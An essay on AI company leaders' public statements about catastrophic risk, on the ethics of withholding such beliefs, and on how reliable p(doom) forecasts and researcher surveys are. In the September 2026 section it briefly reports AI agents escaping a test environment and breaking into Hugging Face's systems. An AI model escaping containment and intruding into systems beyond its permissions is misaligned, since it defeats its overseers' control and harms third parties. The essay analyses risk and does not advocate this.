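# Reasons AI Executives Give for Not Stating Their Beliefs About Catastrophic Risk

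## What AI executives say about catastrophe and what would excuse silence

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are the best known in the West, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are among the leading Chinese ones. Nvidia makes the chips that most of them depend on. Several people who run these companies have said in public that AI might kill everyone, and a few have given a probability. Others talk about serious risks without saying how serious, decline to answer, or call the danger imaginary.

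Executives who don't state their beliefs about catastrophic risk, and people who defend them, tend to give the same reasons. They say that any number would be a guess, that discussing details would help terrorists, that the public or the markets would panic, that securities law forbids it, or that a plaintiff's lawyer would read their words out in court. Some of these may be good reasons, while others may hide a motive such as not wanting to scare off customers. Telling them apart requires a record of what executives have said and a standard for what would excuse saying less.

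### Who has given a number

P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Comparable" is vague, and speakers take advantage of that. Axios' September 2026 article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all for outcomes ranging from people using AI to design biological weapons to systems escaping human control entirely.

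Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that specifies neither a death toll nor a date. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25% and that of Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as 10% to 20%. According to a compilation of executives' statements up to November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, Musk told US senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", then told a Saudi conference in 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". Amodei and Musk may not be talking about the same event, so their figures don't show that Amodei is more worried.

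In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and two co-founders of xAI. The Future of Life Institute lists no signature from Meta's leadership. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it honestly. But the signatories can't easily say that they thought there was no risk.

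Most of the other leaders give no figure. Except for Microsoft's, the statements below come from the Future of Life Institute's compilation.

- Google DeepMind: Hassabis said in October 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 likened AI to nuclear energy, which can do good and could also be "terribly destructive". These are comparisons without a percentage. Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.
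- Meta: in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg filed the danger of deceptive AI under "longer-term theoretical risks", and worried more about an untrustworthy government or company getting a very strong system. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that talk of existential risk was "complete B.S."
- Microsoft: its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft would pursue only a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that stays under human control, without putting odds on the alternative.
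- DeepSeek: the founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, did speak at a state-backed conference in November 2025, and was gloomy about jobs and social upheaval.
- Z.ai: the chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. That is a stronger public act than most Western executives have managed, and still no number.

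Altman's view is harder to identify because his tone has changed so much. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world, and in 2023 he warned of "lights out for all of us". In 2025 he described the prospect as "impressive but manageable" in a post called "The Gentle Singularity". In July 2026 he refused to give a number.

The remaining executive, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, eventually put the probability of catastrophe at zero.

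### September 2026

In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a post calling for "extreme caution". He granted that the world would need powerful AI to defend against other AI, but added that this must not "become an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

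Two days later Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model, and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the safety work cannot withstand the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

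Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes at length a passage of the post that bears on executives' candour. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that many of the senior ones "couch their phrasing" when they talk to journalists, to seem sensible, but admit in private that they are afraid.

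Many people suspected a publicity stunt, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, an adviser to the UN, suggested in a BBC interview that some of it could be "PR and marketing", GDN Online reported. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any Anthropic equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That rules out one motive, but it doesn't show that Coxon described the executives accurately, and Coxon named none of them.

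Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, putting the chance at over 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. The same post, Sky News reported, said that "the risk from present models is low". Hubinger was worried about a later system, one that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself, so the estimate does not apply to the Claude models in use at the time.

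Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, backed them up, writing in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Anthropic declined to comment on its employees' posts. Coxon's post passed 100 million views, and public alarm rose with it.

The chief executives responded at the end of the week. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that the industry was going too fast and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that he proposed a three-part plan for slowing down, and that Anthropic committed to the first part on its own. Choe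 (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* that the other parts would need the rest of the industry and governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

Shontell interviewed Altman on the Friday, and Fortune released the interview the next day. Altman told her that no gamble with humanity is OK, that he would have no problem standing up to investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop, and that the company's share sale was "ill-timed" and would wait until 2027. Her article gives a p(doom) for Musk and for Amodei but not for Altman. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that in a post on X that weekend, Altman also said pacing AI development did not mean stopping,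 but that it "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Huang took the other side, and by 15 September was calling the worries "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). Huang then told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" that AI ends the world by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with Huang's remark a few weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang called the AI leaders who issue warnings "irresponsible" and speculated about their motives. On 23 September the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%. Huang replied that the 10% was "not grounded on science", and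 that such predictions were "hurtful" because they might frighten young people out of going to college (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

Some of this disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Huang's estimate of zero runs only to 2030, while Hubinger's 10% runs to about 2036. Someone who thinks the dangerous systems are five or more years off could accept both. Huang does contradict Coxon, whose claim is about the "end of the decade."

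### Four ways of holding back

From here on, "reticence" means holding back a belief. Huang is not reticent in this sense, assuming his zero is sincere, and neither is LeCun, because each stated a view. They may be badly wrong, but misjudging the evidence is a different failing from hiding one's judgment of it.

In the simplest case, the executive says nothing about catastrophe and changes the subject when asked. This is also the hardest case to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the executive is withholding a belief or doesn't have one. The public record doesn't show whether Liang Wenfeng worries about extinction, has barely thought about it, or is following instructions from Beijing.

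Vagueness is more common in the West. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has spoken of a "non-zero chance" that AI kills everyone, a phrase NDTV used in the headline *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Musk similarly said "above zero" in 2023. Both phrases are true whether the speaker thinks the chance is one in a million or one in two. A listener who assumes that people normally say as much as they know will probably guess low, so a vague phrase can mislead even when it is accurate.

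Refusing to give a number, as Altman did in July, is more open than being vague, because the listener knows that something is missing and can ask why. A person can also decline to give a percentage and still hide little of importance, for example by saying, "I think this could kill us, I think it's a serious possibility, and I don't trust any figure I could give you."

The last form is giving more reassurance than the executive's own beliefs support. An executive who privately puts the odds of disaster at one in five might say on television that there are risks, as with any technology, and that the company is confident of managing them. This is the form that Coxon alleged, and it is the closest of the four to lying. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the hearer to believe. The silent executive asserts nothing, the vague one asserts something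 true but weak, and the one who refuses to give a number admits to refusing. The reassuring executive tries to make the hearer believe something the executive does not. If the executive believes the words are false, the reassurance is a lie. If the executive has chosen statements that are each defensible on their own, it is still deliberate deception.

People also tend to stop asking once an expert has told them that things are under control, whereas they may ask someone else if the expert says nothing.

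The allegation that senior AI figures understate their worries in public is plausible but unproven, and it is unclear how often this happens. Coxon is a first-hand witness with no obvious financial motive, but gave no names or examples. Marks's remark about seniority supports the claim that senior people are privately very worried, but not the claim that they say something milder in public. Altman's shift from "lights out" to "manageable" could be an example, but Altman may also have changed their mind between 2023 and 2025. The senior figures who spoke that September offered little reassurance, Pachocki and Amodei least of all.

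The sorting matters because an excuse for one form may not work for another. If nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, an executive has a decent reason to refuse to give a number, but no reason to say that everything will probably be fine, since that is also an estimate.

### Why there would be a duty to speak

Silence needs an excuse only if there is a duty to speak. The presumption here is that people who expose others to a grave risk owe it to them to say what they believe about it. This duty rests on two grounds.

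One reason for executives to state their beliefs is that other people bear the risk without having agreed to it. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Those passengers could get off and take the train, but nobody can escape an event that kills everyone, and almost none of the eight billion people concerned were asked. Telling them would not amount to getting their consent, but it would let them object, vote, lobby for a law, or decide that the gamble is acceptable. A one-in-ten chance of extinction differs from the risks people routinely impose on strangers without announcing them, for example by driving to work. The risk from any one driver is tiny, the strangers mostly drive too, and everybody already knows that cars kill people.

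The other ground is that the executive knows more than the people at risk. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI companies "have the greatest expertise on how to use those models". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the line, which comes from a passage that names the companies as a source of danger. Their staff also see models months before the public does. This advantage is very large on questions such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing, or whether the company has a plan for controlling the next one. It is much smaller on the overall odds for civilisation, which outsiders have also studied. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on extinction or something similarly severe. By this measure, Hubinger's disclosure that Anthropic had no plan was more valuable than his 10% figure, because nobody outside could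 have said it with authority. Even if an executive's estimate is no better than a well-read outsider's, only the executive knows what it is, and people have an obvious interest in learning that the person building AI thinks it might kill them.

### Defeating the duty, narrowing it, and failing to do either

Calling the duty a presumption doesn't make it weak. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of such duties, which he called prima facie duties, in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Each one binds unless a weightier duty opposes it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the promise if they can help the victims of a road accident on the way. But Ross thought the promise would still matter, so the person should feel some compunction and make it up to the friend somehow. By the same reasoning, even an executive with a good reason for keeping quiet today would owe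 the public something afterwards.

A landlord who has come to believe that her tenants' old boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide should, by default, tell them. She might give several reasons for not doing so.

She might say that the flats are empty until the new boiler goes in. That defeats the duty. It rested on her exposing somebody to a danger, and there is nobody there. (Ross's accident victims defeat a duty by the other route, by outweighing it.)

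She might say that she isn't an engineer and can't put a percentage on the risk. That is true, and it limits how much she has to say, but she still has to say something, such as "I think the boiler may be leaking, I don't know how likely it is, and someone is coming on Thursday." Other reasons might limit when she has to speak or whom she has to tell. If the back door had a broken lock, she should tell the tenants but not pin a notice to the street side of the door.

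Or she might say that the tenants would move out and she would lose the rent. She may well be right, but that doesn't excuse her silence.

Sissela Bok gives a good way to explain what is wrong with that last reason in *Lying* (1978). She asks anyone tempted to deceive to look first for a truthful alternative, then to weigh the moral reasons on each side, and then to imagine defending the choice to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. The landlord could expect her tenants to accept "I kept quiet about the percentage because I didn't have one" as an excuse, but not "I kept quiet about the gas because I needed the rent."

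Bok's publicity test requires people to publicly defend their reason for keeping a secret, which they can usually do without revealing the secret itself. A company can explain why it won't publish instructions for making a pathogen, and most people would agree, without anybody learning how to make one. The objection that the test is biased against secrets, because nobody can defend one in public without giving it away, is a misunderstanding, and I think a common one.

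Bok designed the test for lies and was less strict about secrecy. In *Secrets* (1982), Bok wrote that there is a presumption against lying but need not be one against keeping a secret. That fits the ranking of the four forms, in which reassurance needs a far better excuse than silence does. But Bok also thought that secrecy becomes harder to justify as the people practising it gain power over others, so the head of a frontier AI company would need a stronger justification for it than a private person would.

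The last possibility is that the speaker gives a respectable reason but doesn't really act on it. Suppose the landlord says that she didn't want to alarm anyone. That reason could pass Bok's test in some circumstances. But last winter she sent all four flats an urgent message about burglars in the neighbourhood, along with an offer to rent them a better lock. She seems to avoid alarming her tenants only when alarm wouldn't help her business. In that case her reason is a rationalization, because something else explains her conduct and she drops the stated principle when it conflicts with her interests.

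One way to check whether speakers apply a principle consistently is to look at what they did on other occasions when it would apply. Huang, for example, argues that other people should stop making predictions. If a 10% chance of catastrophe is unscientific because nobody has the evidence to calculate it, so is a 0% chance, which Huang offered within days of objecting to the 10% figure. Perhaps he meant "0%" loosely, to say that there is no evidence worth acting on. But then Hinton deserves an equally charitable reading, since he told CNN in August that the estimate of 10–20% was a "wild guess".

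## Whether a personal probability of catastrophe means anything

On 30 July 2026 a reporter stopped Sam Altman on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman said the odds were "very low", but wouldn't give a number or even a range. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he added that anyone who gave a number must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future. A week later Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026), "It's not zero," and said that anything beyond that would be guessing.

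Plenty of people with no stake in an AI company agree with them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) tells readers flatly that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Spelled out, the argument for keeping quiet runs like this:

1. Nobody has past cases to count, because AI has never destroyed a civilisation.
2. Nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate the answer.
3. Nobody can score the forecasts, so no forecaster can earn trust on this question.
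4. Therefore a personal probability of catastrophe carries no information.
5. Therefore an executive who keeps one back isn't withholding anything.

Altman doesn't apply this argument consistently, since "very low" is itself an estimate. Ibrahim is more consistent, but she signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war, which is odd if the probability could as easily be one in a billion. An executive who fully accepted the argument would have to say he had no idea whether his industry was going to kill everyone, and most listeners would find that more alarming than a number.

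The argument could still be right even if the people who use it don't live by it.

### No cases and no theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the most careful case for the premises. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they go through the ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, which statisticians call the reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, such as whether to group drivers by city, age or car, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could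 have treated that as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, and they seem to be right. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably produce a very low figure, but that figure would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear.

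The other way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a model of how the event would happen. Astronomers do this with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a messier example from the Manhattan Project. Some of the physicists worried that the first nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them worked through the problem and found this very unlikely, but in their 1946 report, a year after the test, they admitted that the experimental foundations were unsatisfactory and called for more work.

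AI has no equivalent of the asteroid curve, or even of the physicists' calculation. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far shakier than anything in the asteroid model. The assumptions also have no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

So both premises are true, and they show that p(doom) isn't a measurement, but an executive still has evidence to go on. Häggström, a mathematician, breaks the worry into claims that a person can examine one at a time: that a machine could far exceed humans at the skills needed to take over the world, that somebody could build it fairly soon, and that it may pursue goals other than human welfare unless its makers align it. Laboratory experiments in which models misbehave despite their developers' efforts bear on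 the last claim, and a chief executive often learns of such results before outsiders do. This evidence should raise or lower a reasonable person's estimate of the risk, though it can't determine whether that estimate should be 7% or 12%.

A probability can be meaningful for an event that can happen only once. When a bookmaker offers nine to one against a candidate in an election, the odds express how strongly the bookmaker expects the candidate to win, as a credence does. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they object that forecasts of AI catastrophe are unreliable and that nobody can justify them.

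### Keeping score

People trust some forecasters whose methods they can't follow, because the forecasters have been right before. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 10% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 10% can't be well or badly calibrated.

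The Brier score gives a forecaster a mark for each prediction. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score grades a forecast against what happened, and a lower score is better. Suppose one executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If 2040 passes without one, the first scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 and the second scores (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. The second score is better, but the lower forecast always scores better when no catastrophe happens, and someone who said 0% without thinking about it would get a perfect score. If a catastrophe does happen and anyone survives to score the forecasts, the scores are 0.81 and 0.9801.

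If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, a hundred comparable and independent cases could settle which forecast was better. The 10% forecaster would come out ahead if six or more of the events happened, and the 1% forecaster if five or fewer did. If the true rate were 10%, the first forecaster would come out ahead about 94% of the time. A single case gives almost no evidence about who was skilful and who was lucky.

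Narayanan and Kapoor see a deeper problem than the shortage of cases. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that a scorekeeper would need about a trillion predictions to be 95% confident of ranking the honest forecaster higher on the Brier score, and about a hundred million on the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

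Those totals rest on the odd assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, luck affects them almost equally and mostly cancels out. The number needed then falls to around a hundred thousand under either score, and only about a thousand of those questions have to be about events rarer than one in a hundred. That is still a lot, but "never" is too strong. The smaller number doesn't make anyone's p(doom) more credible, though, because judging a thousand rare events well in insurance or geopolitics wouldn't show that a forecaster understands superintelligence.

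This premise also holds, so an executive could have an excellent record of predicting revenue, launch dates and test scores, and the public would still have no good reason to trust his estimate of the risk of extinction.

### Catastrophe of what kind, and by when

Even a perfect scoring rule can't grade a forecast unless it's clear what was predicted, and most of the published figures don't make that clear. The statements below are some of the best known from people who work or have worked in the field, with the event and date beside each figure.

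| Speaker | Figure | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | none |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | none |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | "meaningful risk" | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "the very near term" |
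| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 0% | AI ends the world | by 2030 |

Nanda's estimate, which he called "ridiculously high", comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Christiano's warning appears in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, so it can't be more likely than things going really badly. Two people who agree about everything could say 2% and 25% if the first is estimating the chance of extinction and the second is estimating the chance of any really bad outcome.

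A probability of catastrophe is also ambiguous if it doesn't specify a time period. Someone who thinks the chance is a steady 1% a year could truthfully say about 4% by the end of 2030, about 10% within a decade, or about 52% by the end of the century. An interviewer who asked for "your p(doom)" might get any of the three.

One person's probability of catastrophe can vary widely depending on the outcome being estimated. In a 2023 blog post, Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI at 20%, the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, includes only the 46%, in a list that runs from Yann LeCun's "less than 0.01%" to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. The same page warns that the people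 listed mean different things by doom. If the list had used Christiano's 20% instead, he would look about as worried as Geoffrey Hinton.

It is also unclear whether a forecast accounts for people's efforts to prevent the catastrophe. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that humanity could certainly deflect. The chance of extinction would be close to 0%, but people would still need to deflect it. A forecaster could estimate the asteroid risk with human action left out. This is harder for AI, because the risk exists only through human action and companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of selling them, so it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean. An executive who says 10% might mean 10% given everything the industry will do to prevent a catastrophe, or 10% if it carries on as it is.

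This ambiguity is a weak excuse for silence, because an executive can remove most of it by naming an event and a date.

### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried to get better estimates by having people debate them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers. The others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants answered 172 questions, explained their reasoning to one another, and could earn money for persuasive arguments. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers also rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts.

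The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median forecasts of the risk from all causes by 2100. The median domain expert put catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

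The two groups disagreed most about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The estimate at the 75th percentile of AI experts was at least a hundred times the estimate at the 25th percentile of superforecasters. Few of the participants changed their minds after months of exchanging arguments.

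That last result weakens the case for treating the numbers as evidence about the world. An estimate is evidence only if the speaker would have given a different one had the world been different. Four months of argument, with money at stake, left nearly everyone where they started, so the estimates probably depend more on the views people already held than on what they learned. They also depend on who took part. Readers commenting on the announcement noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which extinction risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out.

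By 2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers, and the organisers compared them with the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, which were humbling for all the forecasters.

AI progressed much faster than either the superforecasters or the domain experts had expected. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. On the full set of resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual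 forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that, if forced to choose, one should trust the superforecasters over the experts, because people trained in forecasting tend to beat specialists. In these results, the superforecasters had little advantage on short-range questions, and the experts did better on AI. This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because the organisers found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of the long-term risks. The results therefore don't identify a group of proven forecasters whose p(doom) others could adopt. More of the questions resolve in 2030, and they may better distinguish accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones.

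*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned people put it at 25%. Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks some of this disagreement arises because a single figure combines how likely the event is with how little the speaker knows.

### Surveys of researchers, and what the wording does

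Surveys reach many more people than tournaments do but require much less thought from each. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, and covers people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest wave, run in 2024 and published in 2026. According to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), its main result on catastrophe was that over half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Alexander notes that most were academics with no tie to a company, so the answers are hard to dismiss as marketing.

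Earlier waves of the survey gave lower figures. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, the same as in 2016. In 2023, when 2,778 people took part, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Wording may therefore explain part of the rise to over half in 2024.

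The wording of a question can change people's estimates of small probabilities. One version of the 2023 question asked about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Another version, shown to different respondents, asked about the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control AI. Its median was 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Losing control is only one way the outcome could happen, so the second estimate shouldn't have been higher than the first. The extra detail probably made the danger easier to picture.

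The tournament's organisers found a larger effect when they polled the public. People who answered in odds (one in so many) gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% on a percentage scale and one in a million on an odds scale. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the gap had surprised the team but expected experts and superforecasters to be less prone to it, though nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

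Questions about dates have a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that researchers' median estimates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the survey asked about "full automation of labor" or about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical human.

Critics of the survey think the question itself produces the fear. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made that complaint about the 2023 wave. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked about worries without mentioning extinction. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious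 use and 10% misuse. Another 4% named alignment and control, and some of those answers surely express the same fear.

The two surveys can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is certain and already here. Answers to the open question show which worry comes to mind first. They are fair evidence that extinction isn't at the centre of most researchers' thinking, but they can't show that researchers put the chance near zero.

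Selection effects can outweigh all of this. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 question beforehand, the average answer was 50.5%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes largely to who chose to come. The most recent survey of researchers, which Sandle (2026) covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Asking a large group what to do may be better than asking it for a probability.

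### Too unreliable for what?

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. Their reasons are political as well as statistical. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject, and some forecasters' feeling that the risk is about 10% doesn't meet that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who worry about AI may be more drawn to forecasting it, and that within the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment, so the published estimates probably run high. The figures also make experts' vague fears look precise, but most officials can't make good use of them and come away with only vague fears themselves. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

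Aryeh Englander replied in the comments on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they know this. They could answer that their claim is about the effects of a policy and rests on other evidence, which they promised for a later essay. But the claim is still a forecast about a unique future, so the objection applies to it.

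Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on rare or unique events is useful in general and can help with policy. One reason is accountability, since once people commit to numbers, others can see who keeps predicting AI's progress correctly. The tournament's results weaken this argument for extinction, because accuracy on the near-term questions had no relation to long-term views, but they support it for developments along the way. For example, if an executive said in 2022 that AI wouldn't win a gold medal in mathematics before 2035, the public can count that mistake against his next prediction.

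Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Häggström that no reliable estimate of the risk exists, but they mainly disagree about who has to justify their position. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want restrictions, and say they therefore needn't worry as much about estimates that are too low. Häggström places it on developers, who he says should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. No forecasting method will settle whether the restrictions or the danger needs defending, because that is a moral question about what people may impose on others.

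An executive would have trouble using Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to justify silence, though, because they limit their objection to public policy. They say forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they don't ask anyone to stop publishing them, so long as the forecaster explains the process and the evidence. They praise the 2023 extinction statement for its bluntness while rejecting its substance. A chief executive who states a belief publicly doesn't restrict anybody's freedom, so the demand for a justification that nobody could reasonably reject doesn't apply.

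### Evidence about the world and evidence about the speaker

The argument for silence goes wrong at its fourth step, the claim that a personal probability carries no information. This could mean that the probability is poor evidence about the world or that it is poor evidence about the person who holds it. The lack of past cases, an established theory and scored forecasts supports only the first meaning.

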